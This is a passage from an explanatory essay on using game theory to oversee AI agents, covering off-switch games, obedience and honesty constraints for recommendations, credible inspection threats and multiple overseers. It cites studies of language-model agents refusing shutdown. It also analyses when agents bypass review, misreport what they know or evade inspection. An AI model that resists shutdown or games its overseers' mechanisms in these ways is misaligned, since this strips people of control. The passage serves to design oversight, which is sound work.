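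Nayebi's claims about practical use have become more cautious. The first version, from July 2025, called the framework "implementable" and suggested how to measure each score on current language models, for instance measuring deference by the probability that the model produces a stop token. The version published in February 2026 instead describes the framework as a complete formal solution, but not a ready-made one for current language models.

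### Whether trained obedience makes incentives irrelevant

Training has not always made agents comply whatever the consequences. Agrawal and colleagues cite studies in which single language-model agents refused to shut down so that they could finish a task, in some cases despite explicit instructions to allow shutdown. If developers could train agents to comply unconditionally, an overseer could ignore obedience constraints.

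If training instead produces a preference for deference that competes with other aims, the obedience constraint shows how strong that preference has to be. The required strength depends on which other agents the agent interacts with. Either advertising agent would wait without special training if tested alone, so its developer might conclude that it needed none, but both would act once paired.

It also matters which agents get the training. In the advertising game, training agent 1 always to wait would be enough, because agent 2 would then prefer to wait too. Training only agent 2 would not be enough, because agent 1 would still act. In the review game, both agents would need the training, just as both would need to be paid.

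## Agents that know something the overseer does not

An agent may have run tests or read code that its overseer has not seen, so the overseer's best recommendation can depend on facts only the agent can supply. If the agent cannot report them, it may have a reason not to wait even when it has exactly the same goals as the overseer.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* illustrates this with one human and one AI assistant. The human wants to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. The assistant writes code that is compatible with one of the versions, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Both get the payoff below if the code is run and 0 if it is not.

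| | Legacy code (for 1.0) | Modern code (for 2.0) |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | 3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human learns nothing about the code. On version 1.0 she refuses, because approving would yield 3 or −5 with equal chance. On version 2.0 she approves. The average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code immediately and waits only with modern code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. Garber and colleagues show that the two cannot do better than this without reports. The assistant then bypasses review half the time, although it shares the human's goal and she never makes a mistake.

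The assistant can solve this problem by telling the human which code it has written and then waiting. The human then approves only compatible code, and the average payoff rises to (3 + 5)/4 = 2. More generally, Garber and colleagues prove that always waiting is optimal if the agent can send a different message for each thing it might have observed. Always waiting is also optimal if the human already knows everything relevant that the agent knows, as in the original game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues.

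### When better communication reduces deference

A channel that carries only part of what the agent knows can make it wait less than no channel at all. In an example adapted from the full version of the paper, the agent observes A1, A2 or A3, the human observes B1, B2, B3 or B4, and all twelve combinations are equally likely. The payoffs from taking the action are:

| | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
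| **B1** | 5 | −10 | −1 |
| **B2** | −10 | 5 | −1 |
| **B3** | −10 | −10 | 1.5 |
| **B4** | 10 | 10 | 10 |

- **No communication.** The agent always waits, and the human approves only when she sees B4. The average payoff is 2.50.
- **Two possible messages.** The agent uses them to distinguish A1 from A2, where a wrong decision is expensive, and waits in both cases. When it sees A3, it acts without review. The average payoff is 3.29, compared with 3.25 if it waited after A3 too and sent the same message as for A2.
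- **Three possible messages.** The agent reports exactly what it saw and always waits. The average payoff is 3.46.

The published example has the equivalent of 1 where this table has 1.5. With a value of 1, always waiting ties with the policy of acting on A3, so the proof needs a small correction such as this one.

Other improvements can have the same effect. In a variant of the file-deletion game with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant always waits if the human knows only the first digit of her version. If she knows the full number, it waits only half the time, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. But in another example, letting the human first send the agent one bit of information increases how often it waits from 20% to 40% of cases.

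More information never lowers the best payoff the human and the agent can reach together, as long as the human draws the right conclusions from the agent's behaviour. If she ignores what she could learn from the agent's decision to wait, knowing more can leave her worse off. An agent that shares her goal could then have a reason to keep her less informed. Garber and colleagues also caution that the payoffs may leave out some of what the human cares about, in which case she may want more review than the policy with the highest payoff gives her.

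### Honesty and obedience together

Agents with different aims may lie about what they know. Roger Myerson showed in 1982 how a mediator, here the overseer, could account for this. The overseer announces a rule τ, which gives the probability of each joint recommendation after each combination of reports. Each agent then privately reports its information, and the overseer draws and sends its recommendations as before.

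The rule is a communication equilibrium if no agent can gain by lying, disobeying or doing both, provided the others are honest and obedient. Write tᵢ for agent i's true information, rᵢ for its report, and δ for a plan that assigns an actual action to each recommended one. Then for every agent i and every tᵢ, rᵢ and δ,

Σ P(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) τ(a | tᵢ, t₋ᵢ) uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ, t) ≥ Σ P(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) τ(a | rᵢ, t₋ᵢ) uᵢ(δ(aᵢ), a₋ᵢ, t)

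where the sums run over what the other agents might know and what the overseer might recommend. The left side is the agent's expected payoff from honesty and obedience. The right side is its payoff from reporting rᵢ and then following the plan δ. If rᵢ = tᵢ, this is the obedience constraint.

An overseer that checked honesty and obedience separately could miss a profitable combination. Suppose that in the review game, agent 1's change is equally likely to be sturdy or fragile, and only agent 1 knows which. If the change is fragile, agent 1 gets 3 instead of 7 by acting alone. The overseer uses this rule:

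- If agent 1 reports a fragile change, both agents should wait.
- If it reports a sturdy change, agent 1 should act alone 90% of the time and agent 2 should act alone 10% of the time.

When the change is sturdy, agent 1 expects 6.5 if it reports honestly and obeys. It would get 6 by calling the change fragile and then waiting as told. It also has no reason to disobey after an honest report. But if it says "fragile" and then acts, agent 2 will be waiting and agent 1 gets 7. The overseer can fix the rule by letting agent 1 act whenever it reports a sturdy change. Agent 2 is still willing to wait every time, because agent 1 acts half the time.

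### Why one round of reports is enough

When the agents act only once and the standard is Nash equilibrium, a more elaborate system, such as several rounds of encrypted messages, can achieve no more than an overseer who takes reports from the agents and gives them recommendations. This follows from the revelation principle. *Sequential Equilibria in Games with Communication* explains that a mediator who does these two things can reproduce any outcome the players could reach in equilibrium by communicating.

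To see why, suppose the agents reach some equilibrium with an arbitrary communication system. The overseer can replace that system as follows:

1. Ask each agent for its private information.
2. Simulate the original conversation, sending on each agent's behalf the messages that an agent with the reported information would have sent.
3. Work out which action each agent would have taken at the end.
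4. Privately recommend that action.

If the agents are honest and obedient, the outcome is the same as in the original system. Suppose an agent could gain by reporting r instead of t and then replacing some of the recommended actions. In the original system, it could have gained just as much by sending the messages of an agent with information r and making the same replacements before acting, so the original strategies could not have been an equilibrium. The new system gives it no extra opportunities, because it learns only its recommended action, not the messages that led to it.

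This makes the overseer's search much smaller. Like the obedience constraints, the combined constraints are linear in the rule's probabilities, so the overseer can still use linear programming. An agent with two possible pieces of information and three options has 27 plans for each combination of truth and report, which makes 108 cases. In two of these the agent reports honestly and obeys, so 106 constraints remain.

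The principle is equally useful for proving that an outcome is impossible. If no honest and obedient rule produces it, no conversation among the agents will produce it in equilibrium either. But the principle does not guarantee that agents will choose the honest equilibrium, and it can fail when they act over several stages.

### When reports add nothing

Suppose two agents share a maintenance window in which only one can safely make a change. Each agent's change is equally likely to be worth 1 or 3 to it, independently of the other's, and only that agent knows the value. An agent that acts alone gets the value of its change, and an agent that waits gets 0. If both act, each gets −2.

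The overseer wants the more valuable change to go ahead. The total would then be 3, or 1 if both changes were worth 1, and it would average 2.5.

Let x(r) be an agent's chance of acting after it reports r, averaged over what the other agent might report. If the rule never lets both agents act, an agent whose change is worth v expects v · x(r), so it prefers the report that gives it the better chance of acting, whatever v is. Agents will therefore report honestly only if x(1) = x(3). An agent's chance of acting then does not depend on what its change is worth, so the changes that go ahead are worth 2 on average. Since at most one agent acts, the expected total cannot exceed 2.

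The overseer can reach this total by publicly tossing a coin to decide who acts. The chosen agent gains by acting, and the other avoids a collision by waiting. The agents could do the same with a jointly controlled lottery, so neither the reports nor the overseer adds anything.

If the overseer's rule treats the agents alike, deterring exaggeration by occasionally telling both to act when both report 3 wipes out the benefit of favouring the more valuable change. Suppose a report of 3 increases an agent's chance of acting alone by Δ. Favouring the more valuable change then raises the average total by Δ. But an agent with a change worth 1 would also gain Δ by exaggerating, so to deter it, reporting 3 must also increase an agent's average loss from collisions by at least Δ. Across the two agents, this extra loss cancels the gain, and each collision also wastes a maintenance window.

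Payments can encourage honest reports. The overseer could let the agent with the higher report act, toss a coin after a tie, and pay 0.5 to each agent that reports 1. An agent with a change worth 1 then expects 0.75 if it is honest (0.25 from acting and 0.5 from the payment) and 0.75 if it exaggerates, so it gains nothing by lying. An agent with a change worth 3 expects 2.25 if it is honest and 1.25 if it lies. The total value of the changes rises by 0.5 to 2.5, but the payments also average 0.5.

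### How noise can make a report credible

In other games, a mediator can make honesty worthwhile without payments by passing on only part of what it hears. In an example from Myerson's textbook, one player knows the state of the world and another chooses among three actions. Here, agent 1 knows whether a change works, and agent 2 decides whether to act on it, wait for review or shut down. The two states are equally likely, and agent 1's payoff is listed first.

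| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Change works** | 2, 3 | 0, 2 | −1, 0 |
| **Change fails** | 1, 0 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |

If agent 2 believed agent 1, it would act when told that the change works and shut down when told that it fails. Agent 1 would then claim that a failing change works, to get 1 instead of 0. A direct message therefore gives agent 2 no information, and agent 2 always waits. Agent 1 gets 1 on average, and agent 2 gets 2.

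Myerson's solution is an unreliable messenger, such as a pigeon that is lost half the time. Agent 1 sends the pigeon only if the change works, and agent 2 acts if it arrives. If no pigeon arrives, agent 2 puts the chance that the change works at 1/3, which makes waiting as good as shutting down, so it waits. When the change fails, agent 1 gets a payoff of 2 by sending nothing and an average of 1.5 by sending a pigeon. Both agents gain from the noise, with agent 1 averaging 1.5 overall and agent 2 averaging 2.25.

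An overseer can do better still for agent 2:

- If agent 1 reports that the change works, recommend "act" with probability 2/3 and "wait" otherwise.
- If it reports that the change fails, recommend "wait" with probability 2/3 and "off" otherwise.

Agent 2 now averages 2.5, the most any honest and obedient rule can give it. Agent 1 expects 4/3 in either state. But agent 2 waits less often as it becomes better informed. It always waits without the messenger, 75% of the time with the pigeon, and 50% of the time under this rule. An overseer that wanted only to maximize review would do better to pass on no information.

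Some evidence suggests that mediation also works in practice. According to *Bayesian Elicitation* (2019), a laboratory experiment by Blume, Lai and Lim found that mediation made senders reveal more of what they knew and raised the receivers' payoffs.

An agent may want approval whether or not its work is good. *The Bounds of Mediated Communication* (Corrao and Dai, 2023) studies this kind of sender, whose payoff depends only on what the receiver does. In the paper's example, a seller knows whether a product suits general users or specialists. There are two general users and one specialist, and each buys if they think the product has at least a 1/3 chance of suiting them.

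Suppose the buyers initially put the chance that it suits specialists at 20%. With direct talk, the seller can expect at most two sales. An online platform can improve on this with the following rule:

- If the seller reports a specialist product, say "specialist" with probability 1/3 and "unclear" otherwise.
- If the seller reports a general product, say "general" with probability 2/3 and "unclear" otherwise.

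After "unclear", the buyers put the chance of a specialist product at exactly 1/3, so all three buy. Two buy after "general" and one after "specialist". The seller expects 7/3 sales whatever it reports, so it has no reason to lie. If the platform could verify the product itself, it could raise average sales to 2.6.

Corrao and Dai prove that whenever verification would give the sender a higher payoff than direct talk, a mediator that relies on unverified reports gives the sender less than verification would. They measure success by the sender's payoff, so overseers would have to calculate separately how much verification would benefit them.

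### Paying for honesty with information

In these examples, one player has information and another acts. When every agent has private information and also acts, the overseer can reward an honest report by telling the agent more about the others. *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?* (Dai and Merotto, 2026) works out when this reward is enough in a class of games where each player wants to do more of something when the others do more. The main example is firms setting prices.

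A firm's report has two effects: it influences its competitors' prices, and it determines how much the firm learns about those prices before setting its own. The overseer has to offset any gain from manipulating competitors with more useful information after an honest report. Whether this is possible depends on what the firms know privately:

- **Costs.** High-cost firms want to charge more themselves but benefit less when competitors charge more, because they earn less on each extra sale. To make the firms honest, the overseer would have to reward low-cost reports with higher competitors' prices. But the recommendations that firms will obey associate higher competitors' prices with high-cost reports. These requirements conflict, so the firms set the same prices as they would without communication.
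- **Demand.** Firms with high demand want to charge more and also benefit more when competitors do. Provided that prices are at or above cost, honest communication is possible if the lowest possible demand is far enough below average.

In the demand case, the overseer can ask each firm whether its demand is above or below a cutoff. If all firms report low demand, the overseer sometimes announces this publicly. A firm that reports low demand therefore faces competitors' prices that are lower on average, but it learns more about them. Public talk between the firms cannot create this trade-off, because each firm hears everyone's messages whatever it says. Each firm would send whatever message raised its competitors' prices, so no firm would believe the others.

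Dai and Merotto find that every communication equilibrium leaves each firm at least as well off as it would be without communication. But whenever sharing information could raise the firms' combined payoff, honest reporting yields less than a mediator could achieve by observing the facts directly. The mediator can reach that higher payoff if the firms agree to give it access to their information before they learn it themselves. For AI agents, this suggests securing access to logs or test results before a task begins, rather than asking each agent afterwards what it found.

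### An overseer with its own information

An overseer that observes the relevant facts itself does not need honesty constraints. Its recommendation rule only has to make each agent willing to obey, given what the agent already knows and what it can infer from its recommendation. Such a rule is a Bayes correlated equilibrium. *Information design in multi-stage games* calls the mediator in this equilibrium "omniscient". The overseer that could tell when the database was fragile used a rule of this kind.

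In the maintenance-window game, an overseer who sees both values can tell the agent with the more valuable change to act, which raises the total from 2 to 2.5. The overseer only needs to see one of the values, and neither agent has to report anything. If agent 1's change is worth 3, agent 1 should act. If it is worth 1, agent 2 should act, because its change is worth at least 1, and 2 on average. The total is again (3 + 2)/2 = 2.5.

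However, an overseer who uses information can also reveal it to an agent. In the Gaussian off-switch game, an agent with μ = 0.48, σ² = 1 and β = 1 waits, because its threshold, σ²/2β, is 0.5. Suppose the overseer runs a test whose error also has a variance of 1. Learning the result would reduce the agent's σ² to 0.5 and its threshold to 0.25. If the result were 0.48, the agent's estimate would stay at 0.48, which is above the new threshold, so the agent would act.

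The overseer's recommendation can reveal a test result that the overseer has not disclosed. If the overseer recommended waiting only after results very close to 0.48, the agent could infer the result and would act because it had been told to wait. If the overseer published every result, the agent would wait in only about 22% of cases, act in 63% and shut down in 15%. If the overseer always recommended waiting, whatever the test showed, the agent would learn nothing from the recommendation and would wait every time.

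Saying nothing does not make an overconfident agent wait. An agent that expects its action to be worth 0.6 acts if it learns nothing more. If it learned the true value, it would act on every good action and shut down on every bad one, so it would still never wait. But if the overseer knows the true value and tells the agent to act when that value is between 1.1 and 1.5 and to wait otherwise, the agent obeys and waits in about 88% of cases.

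This works because the agent loses most by waiting when an action is moderately good, since the human reviewer sometimes blocks such actions by mistake but almost always approves very good ones. Once the overseer exempts the moderately good actions, the agent is willing to submit the rest. But the overseer must keep to the exemption, because an agent that expected to hear "wait" for moderately good actions too would go back to acting every time.

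## Long tasks and several overseers, where the revelation principle fails

On a long task, agents act, learn and report more than once, and one may already have disobeyed when the overseer makes the next recommendation. Françoise Forges showed in 1986 that the revelation principle still holds for Nash equilibrium in games with several stages, so honest reports and obeyed recommendations can achieve whatever any other communication system can. But a Nash equilibrium may rest on threats that nobody would want to carry out. Sequential equilibrium excludes such threats, and Sugaya and Wolitzky (2021) prove in *The Revelation Principle in Multistage Games* that the principle can fail under this stricter standard.

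### An inspection backed by a threat

Their example is an abstract game with three stages. It could describe an agent that runs a job, an overseer that looks for it, and a second agent that controls the first one's access:

1. The overseer sends agent 1 a message. Agent 1 then runs its job in sandbox A, in sandbox B or on the live system.
2. Agent 1 alone learns whether its code was faulty, which has a probability of 1/2. It reports to the overseer, who inspects one of the two sandboxes.
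3. The overseer and agent 2 see whether the inspection found the job. Agent 2 then either revokes agent 1's access or leaves it alone.

Agent 1 gains 1 if the inspection misses its job, loses 3 if it used the live system, and loses 1 if agent 2 revokes its access. Agent 2 loses 1 if it revokes access, unless faulty code ran on the live system, in which case it loses nothing by revoking.

Suppose the overseer wants to find the job every time, and also wants each sandbox used half the time to spread the load. It can toss a coin to choose a sandbox, tell agent 1 to use it, and inspect it. If the job is not there, the overseer tells agent 2 to revoke access. Agent 1 gets 0 by obeying. Switching sandboxes would gain it 1 and lose it 1, and using the live system would leave it with −3, so it has no reason to disobey. Following the recommendations is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and agent 2 never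 has to revoke access.

But if the job were missing, agent 2 would obey only if it was certain that agent 1 had run faulty code on the live system. Sequential equilibrium limits what agent 2 may believe. If everybody, including the overseer, made every possible mistake with some tiny probability, agent 2 could calculate how likely each explanation for the missing job was. Its belief must be the limit of this calculation as the probabilities of mistakes shrink to zero.

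With only reports and recommended actions, no pattern of mistakes gives agent 2 the belief it needs:

- **Stage 1.** The overseer can recommend only A or B, even by mistake, because an obedient agent must be willing to follow every recommendation it might hear. The live system gives agent 1 at most −2, and a sandbox gives it at least −1, so it would never obey a recommendation to use the live system. It can end up there only through its own mistake.
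- **Stage 2.** After that mistake, agent 1 sends whichever report makes it least likely to lose its access. Its payoff does not depend on whether the code was faulty, so it secures the same chance of revocation in both cases.
- **Stage 3.** A recommendation to revoke is therefore no more likely after faulty code than after sound code. Agent 2 puts the chance that faulty code ran on the live system at 1/2 or less, so revoking would cost it at least 1/2 on average. It refuses, and agent 1 can switch sandboxes safely.

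### The free pass

Sugaya and Wolitzky solve the problem by adding one message, a "free pass", in which the overseer promises to ignore whatever agent 1 reports and leave its access unchanged. The overseer never intends to send it, but might do so by mistake. An agent with a free pass can't lose access because of what it reports, so it reports honestly even if it has strayed onto the live system.

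Agent 2 now has another explanation for a recommendation to revoke. The overseer may have sent a free pass by mistake, agent 1 may have strayed onto the live system and reported faulty code, and the overseer may then have broken its promise by mistake. Let each of these three mistakes have probability 1/k. With a 1/2 chance of faulty code, the whole sequence has probability 1/(2k³). After an ordinary recommendation, let agent 1 stray to each of the two wrong places with probability only 1/k⁴. As k grows, the free pass becomes a far more likely explanation than straying after an ordinary recommendation. Agent 2's belief that faulty code ran on the live system is about 80% when k is 10, 97% when k is 100 and 99.7% when k is 1,000. In the limit, agent 2 is certain of this, so it is willing to revoke access, and agent 1 stays in the right sandbox.

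A calculation that goes beyond the paper suggests that how much the overseer would lose without the free pass depends on how much it cares about using both sandboxes. The threat fails only if it accompanies both recommendations, so the overseer can drop it from "use A", which then serves as the free pass. An agent told to use A can then evade inspection without punishment, so after recommending A the overseer has to inspect each sandbox half the time. If it still recommends each sandbox equally often, it finds the job 3/4 of the time, and no rule that uses only reports and recommended actions does better. An overseer that didn't mind which sandbox agent 1 used could always recommend B, never intentionally saying "use A", and find the job every time.

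The overseer could also use "run it on the live system" as a code for the free pass. This needs no new message, but agent 1 would no longer be taking its recommendations literally. Sugaya and Wolitzky give a second example, with four players, in which every recommendation already has another use, so an extra message is unavoidable. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2019), an earlier draft with the same title, shows that one extra message per agent at each stage is always enough.

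Changing agent 2's incentives would also work. If agent 2 gained slightly more than 1 by revoking access after faulty code had run on the live system, a belief of 1/2 would be enough, and the overseer would not need the free pass.

### Which threats remain credible

An overseer can work out what is achievable without searching through every possible communication system, by using an idea Roger Myerson introduced in 1986. An action is *codominated* if no belief could justify it, given what the agent has observed and assuming that the others will avoid codominated actions later. If the inspection finds the job in a sandbox, revoking access is codominated, because agent 2 can see that the live system was not involved. If the inspection finds nothing, revoking access is not codominated, because faulty code might have run on the live system.

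Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that some communication system can produce an outcome in sequential equilibrium exactly when an honest and obedient rule can produce it in Nash equilibrium without ever recommending a codominated action, even after someone has deviated. An overseer can therefore delete the codominated actions from the game and look for the best honest and obedient rule in what remains, which is still a problem with linear constraints. Some of the resulting outcomes may need an extra message to implement.

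Myerson had already proved the same characterization for a more permissive standard, sequential communication equilibrium. His standard lets agent 2 believe that mistaken recommendations to revoke occur when faulty code has run on the live system, without an explanation of how the overseer could have known. The free pass provides that explanation. Sugaya and Wolitzky define a general version of this permissive standard, called conditional probability perfect Bayesian equilibrium, and prove that the revelation principle holds in full under it.

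An overseer whose agents may already have deviated can thus recommend any response that an agent could justify by *some* sequence of events consistent with its own observations. These events can be unlikely by ordinary standards, because the deviation itself was supposed to have probability zero. This makes the result fragile when accidents happen. Suppose the inspection overlooks one job in a hundred. Agent 2 would then sometimes see an unsuccessful inspection even though agent 1 had obeyed, and would blame the inspection. It would refuse to revoke access, and the overseer would find the job no more than half the time, whatever messages it sent.

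The revelation principle does hold for sequential equilibrium in several kinds of game:

- **Deviations that nobody can detect for certain.** The unreliable inspection is an example. Nash and sequential equilibrium then allow the same outcomes.
- **A single agent.**
- **Agents that only report.** They have private information, but the overseer takes all the actions.
- **Agents that only act.** They choose actions but have no private information about the task.
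- **Some games of social learning.** An overseer might, for instance, encourage some commuters to try an unfamiliar route so that later ones can learn from it. The guarantee lapses if commuters choose repeatedly and slow each other down.

The revelation principle is least reliable when several agents hold private information and act on it over time, as AI agents working together on a long project would. Robert Townsend proposed letting players report their entire history again at every stage, so that one that had lied could correct the record. Sugaya and Wolitzky find that this adds no new outcomes, so giving AI agents a chance to confess would not by itself widen the overseer's options.

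In their results, agents can also attribute surprises to the overseer's mistakes. If agent 2 thought the overseer could not err, it could not suppose that agent 1 had received a free pass, and the threat would fail again. Dino Gerardi and Myerson showed in 2007 that some outcomes cannot be achieved when the mediator cannot make mistakes. An overseer with a reputation for perfect reliability may therefore have fewer credible threats than one that occasionally makes mistakes.

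### When the overseer's own mistakes matter

The best rule for the review game passed Huang and colleagues' test, correlated perfect equilibrium, which attributes every mistake to the mediator. The test applies only to single-stage games, but it shows how errors can change which recommendations agents will follow.

A rule therefore fails if it ever recommends a weakly dominated action, meaning one that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. Suppose an agent in the review game got 6 instead of 7 by acting alone. Agent 1 would then be willing to act if it was sure that agent 2 would wait, since acting and waiting would both give it 6. But if the overseer might mistakenly tell agent 2 to act as well, agent 1 would do better to defer by waiting, because it gets 0 if both act and 2 if it waits while agent 2 acts.

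Errors from a single source can also mislead several agents at once. Myerson's older test assumes that mistakes by two players are far rarer than mistakes by one. Huang and colleagues drop this assumption, since one fault in a communication channel could garble everybody's recommendations. They prove that whether a correlated equilibrium passes the resulting test depends only on which actions it ever recommends to each player, regardless of how often. However, two rules may each pass while choosing between them by coin toss fails, so an overseer who alternates between two tested rules would have to test the combination as well.

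### Finding the best rule, one step at a time

*Action Recommendations for Sequentially Rational Strategic Agents* (Sun and Nayyar, 2026) requires obedience to be optimal at every step, whatever has happened before. In its model, the overseer and two agents all see the current state and the full history, including past recommendations. Only the current recommendations are private. The method starts with the last step and uses a linear program to choose recommendations for each possible state. The agents' expected payoffs at that step then enter the obedience constraints for the step before, and so on back to the beginning.

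They apply it to two agents that send data packets over a shared channel for ten steps. If the channel can carry three packets at a time and the agents send more, nothing gets through and each agent loses 0.1. The overseer values fairness, so when each agent holds two packets, it would like each to send one. But an agent that expects the other to send one would rather send two.

The last step is the review game again. The temptation g is 1, for the extra packet, and the collision loss ℓ is 1.1, for the penalty and the packet the agent would otherwise have delivered. By the formula ℓ/(ℓ + 2g), the overseer can then recommend equal shares about 35% of the time. Sun and Nayyar get the same result by computation, with the overseer recommending unequal shares 64% of the time. On the first step the overseer recommends unequal shares only 2% of the time, probably because an agent that holds back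 a packet can still send it later.

The three versions of the problem that they compare show what obedience costs:

| | Overseer's score | Each agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| Direct control of the agents | 44.83 | 8.01 |
| Direct control, with a guaranteed average for each agent | 43.55 | 8.67 |
| Recommendations obeyed after every history | 43.33 | 8.67 |

Most of the overseer's loss comes from having to leave the agents better off. It loses only a further 0.22, or about 0.5%, from making obedience optimal at every step. In another case, where the channel can carry only one packet, the overseer sometimes tells both agents to transmit, knowing that neither packet will get through. It would prefer that neither transmitted, but each agent would disobey a recommendation not to transmit.

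Sun and Nayyar claim that no other rule does better, but they overlook in their proof that an overseer can punish disobedience with worse recommendations later. Suppose the two agents play the review game and then the cyber crisis game. The method works backwards from the crisis, where it always recommends waiting and both agents get 6. The first stage is then the ordinary review game, in which both agents wait at most half the time.

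A rule that depends on the agents' past actions can do better. The overseer tells both agents to wait in the review game. If both obey, it tells them to wait in the crisis too. If either acts, it tells both to act in the crisis, where each gets 3. An agent that acts in the first stage gains 1 immediately and loses 3 later, so both agents always wait in both stages. The threat is credible for the agents because both acting is an equilibrium of the crisis game. The threat would still work if the crisis were uncertain, provided its probability was at least 1/3.

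Rules of this kind are harder to compute. The channel example has 16 possible states and ten steps, so the backward method needs only 160 small linear programs. If recommendations can depend on the whole history, the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of steps. The overseer also has to choose early and late recommendations together, and in Sun and Nayyar's formulation the constraints are then nonlinear.

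Zhang and Sandholm showed in 2022 that a different formulation can avoid part of this difficulty. A mediator that receives and remembers reports can find its best communication equilibrium in time that grows polynomially with the size of the game tree, the diagram of every possible sequence of moves. Finding the best equilibrium is NP-hard for the common kinds of correlated equilibrium in games with several moves, where the mediator takes no reports, so no known method is fast in every case. Asking agents for reports can therefore make the overseer's calculation easier. But the tree may be enormous, since two agents that each choose among waiting, acting and shutting down ten times can produce nearly 3.5 billion sequences of actions.

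### An overseer that cannot commit

In the two-stage example, if an agent acts in the review game, the overseer has to tell both agents to act in the crisis, even though it would rather not and they would still follow a recommendation to wait. An overseer that could change its mind would tell them to wait. Agents that expected this would have nothing to fear from acting earlier, and joint waiting in the first stage would fall back to at most 1/2. Sun and Nayyar's backward method gives the right answer for an overseer that can change its mind, because such an overseer makes a new choice at every step.

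Honest reports are also harder to obtain when the overseer cannot commit to a rule. In Myerson's example of the unreliable messenger, the best rule for agent 2 sometimes recommended waiting even though the overseer knew from agent 1's report that acting or shutting down would be better. An overseer that wanted to help agent 2 and could revise its recommendation would instead recommend whatever agent 1's report showed to be best. Agent 1 would then have the same reason to lie as if it spoke to agent 2 directly, so agent 2 would go back to waiting every time, and its average payoff would fall from 2.5 to 2.

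Doval and Skreta observe that economists often assume long-term commitment because it lets them use the revelation principle to simplify the search for the best mechanism. Helmut Bester and Roland Strausz showed in 2001 that without such commitment, a designer facing a single agent can still ask for the agent's information directly, but the agent may have to misreport some of the time. The designer then learns less that it could use against the agent. In 2000 they had shown that even this weaker version of the principle can fail with several agents.

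An overseer could bind itself by having software issue the recommendations and letting the AI agents inspect the code. This would work only if the agents could not appeal to a human who might override the software. If the agents also concluded that the software never made mistakes, the overseer could no longer use threats that depend on the possibility of error.

### Several overseers

Agents from different organizations may answer to different overseers. Suppose each agent in the review game has its own overseer, and the two overseers draw their recommendations independently. Neither agent can then infer anything about the other's recommendation from its own, so the agents will obey only if their actions form a Nash equilibrium. The highest achievable probability that both agents wait falls from 1/2 to 4/9, the same as for agents that can only talk to each other.

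The overseers could use a shared random draw to choose their recommendations. But if each overseer sees the whole draw and cares only about its own agent, it will tell that agent to act whenever the draw assigns waiting to both. To prevent this, each overseer must learn only its own agent's part of the draw, which requires a trusted third party, encryption or a protocol like Bárány's.

Two overseers with the same aims can also undermine each other's advice. Suppose both advise two agents, and each agent should act only if both overseers tell it to, so that either overseer can hold an action for review. Each overseer independently uses the rule that would be best if it were the only one. An agent that hears "wait" from both now puts the chance that the other agent will act at only 1/9, since both overseers must have chosen the other agent. It needs a chance of at least 1/3 to be willing to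 wait, so it acts. An agent that hears "wait" from one overseer and "act" from the other also acts, because it knows that one overseer has told the other agent to wait. The second overseer was meant to add caution, but it makes the risk of collision too low for the agents to be willing to wait.

When one overseer tells an agent something, the agent gains private information that the other overseer lacks. The agent's report omits this information if it covers only facts about the task. If the second overseer asks what the first one said, the second's recommendations can depend on the first's rule, and the first can respond by making that rule depend on the second's. Economists call this common agency, and Sugaya and Wolitzky list it and limited commitment as separate reasons why results like the revelation principle can fail. Attar and colleagues (2025) find that a designer competing with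 others can also gain by telling different agents different things about how its mechanism works.

Overseers that agree on their aims can avoid these problems by issuing all their recommendations through one body, like the joint centre in the cyber crisis. In the review game, that body could make a single draw and restore the ceiling of 1/2. Rival overseers would first have to agree on the rule, and each would have to give up the option of briefing its own agent privately.

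## Experiments in which people receive recommendations

The theory of mediators assumes that players obey a recommendation when they cannot gain by disobeying. Economists have tested this assumption by paying people to play small games in which a computer privately recommends a move to each player. Many of these games, like the review game, are versions of Chicken. This section calls the cautious move "wait" and the aggressive move "act", though the participants usually saw other labels and had nothing to submit for review.

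### Rules that people followed and rules they ignored

Duffy and Feltovich (2010), in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, tested four recommendation rules with these payoffs:

| | Player 2 waits | Player 2 acts |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 waits** | 7, 7 | 3, 9 |
| **Player 1 acts** | 9, 3 | 0, 0 |

The 192 participants, mostly undergraduates in Pittsburgh, played 40 rounds against changing opponents and received recommendations in 20 of those rounds. Each participant faced only one of the rules. The experimenters announced the rule's probabilities, told participants that following the recommendations was optional, and after every round showed each player what the computer had recommended to the opponent. They paid participants a dollar a point for two randomly chosen rounds. Participants earned about $15 on average, including a $5 fee for turning up.

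| | Equal thirds | Taking turns | Low payoff | Mostly wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule tells both to wait | 33% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Rule tells one to act | 67% | 100% | 80% | 20% |
| Rule tells both to act | 0% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Payoff if everyone obeys | 6.33 | 6.00 | 4.80 | 6.80 |
| Actual payoff | 5.44 | 5.65 | 5.18 | 5.35 |
| Players obeyed "wait" | 73% | 78% | 63% | 61% |
| Players obeyed "act" | 74% | 57% | 48% | 51% |
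| Both waited | 28% | 32% | 33% | 36% |

Some of this obedience is coincidence. In the mixed equilibrium, players wait 60% of the time, and people without recommendations behaved roughly that way. Someone who ignored all advice would therefore still appear to obey about 60% of recommendations to wait and 40% of those to act. Compared with these rates, the first two rules had a clear effect and the other two had little.

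"Mostly wait", the rule an overseer would like best, is the only one of the four that violates the obedience constraint. A player told to wait puts the chance that the opponent was told the same at 8/9, and so expects to gain about 1.44 by acting if the opponent obeys. About three-quarters of players obeyed "wait" in the early rounds, but little more than half did by the end. Asking for too much deference barely raised how often both players waited, from 34% without recommendations to 36%.

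The low-payoff rule satisfies the constraint, but people largely ignored it too. Duffy and Feltovich conclude that recommendations work only if they come from a correlated equilibrium that pays more than the available Nash equilibria.

Even the successful rules did less than the theory predicts. Average payoffs did not differ significantly between the four rules, and the equal-thirds rule reduced joint waiting from 34% to 28%. This is partly because only a third of that rule's recommendations are for both players to wait. The best rule for these payoffs would raise that share to 3/7, or about 43%, but Duffy and Feltovich did not test it.

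### Doubt about the other player

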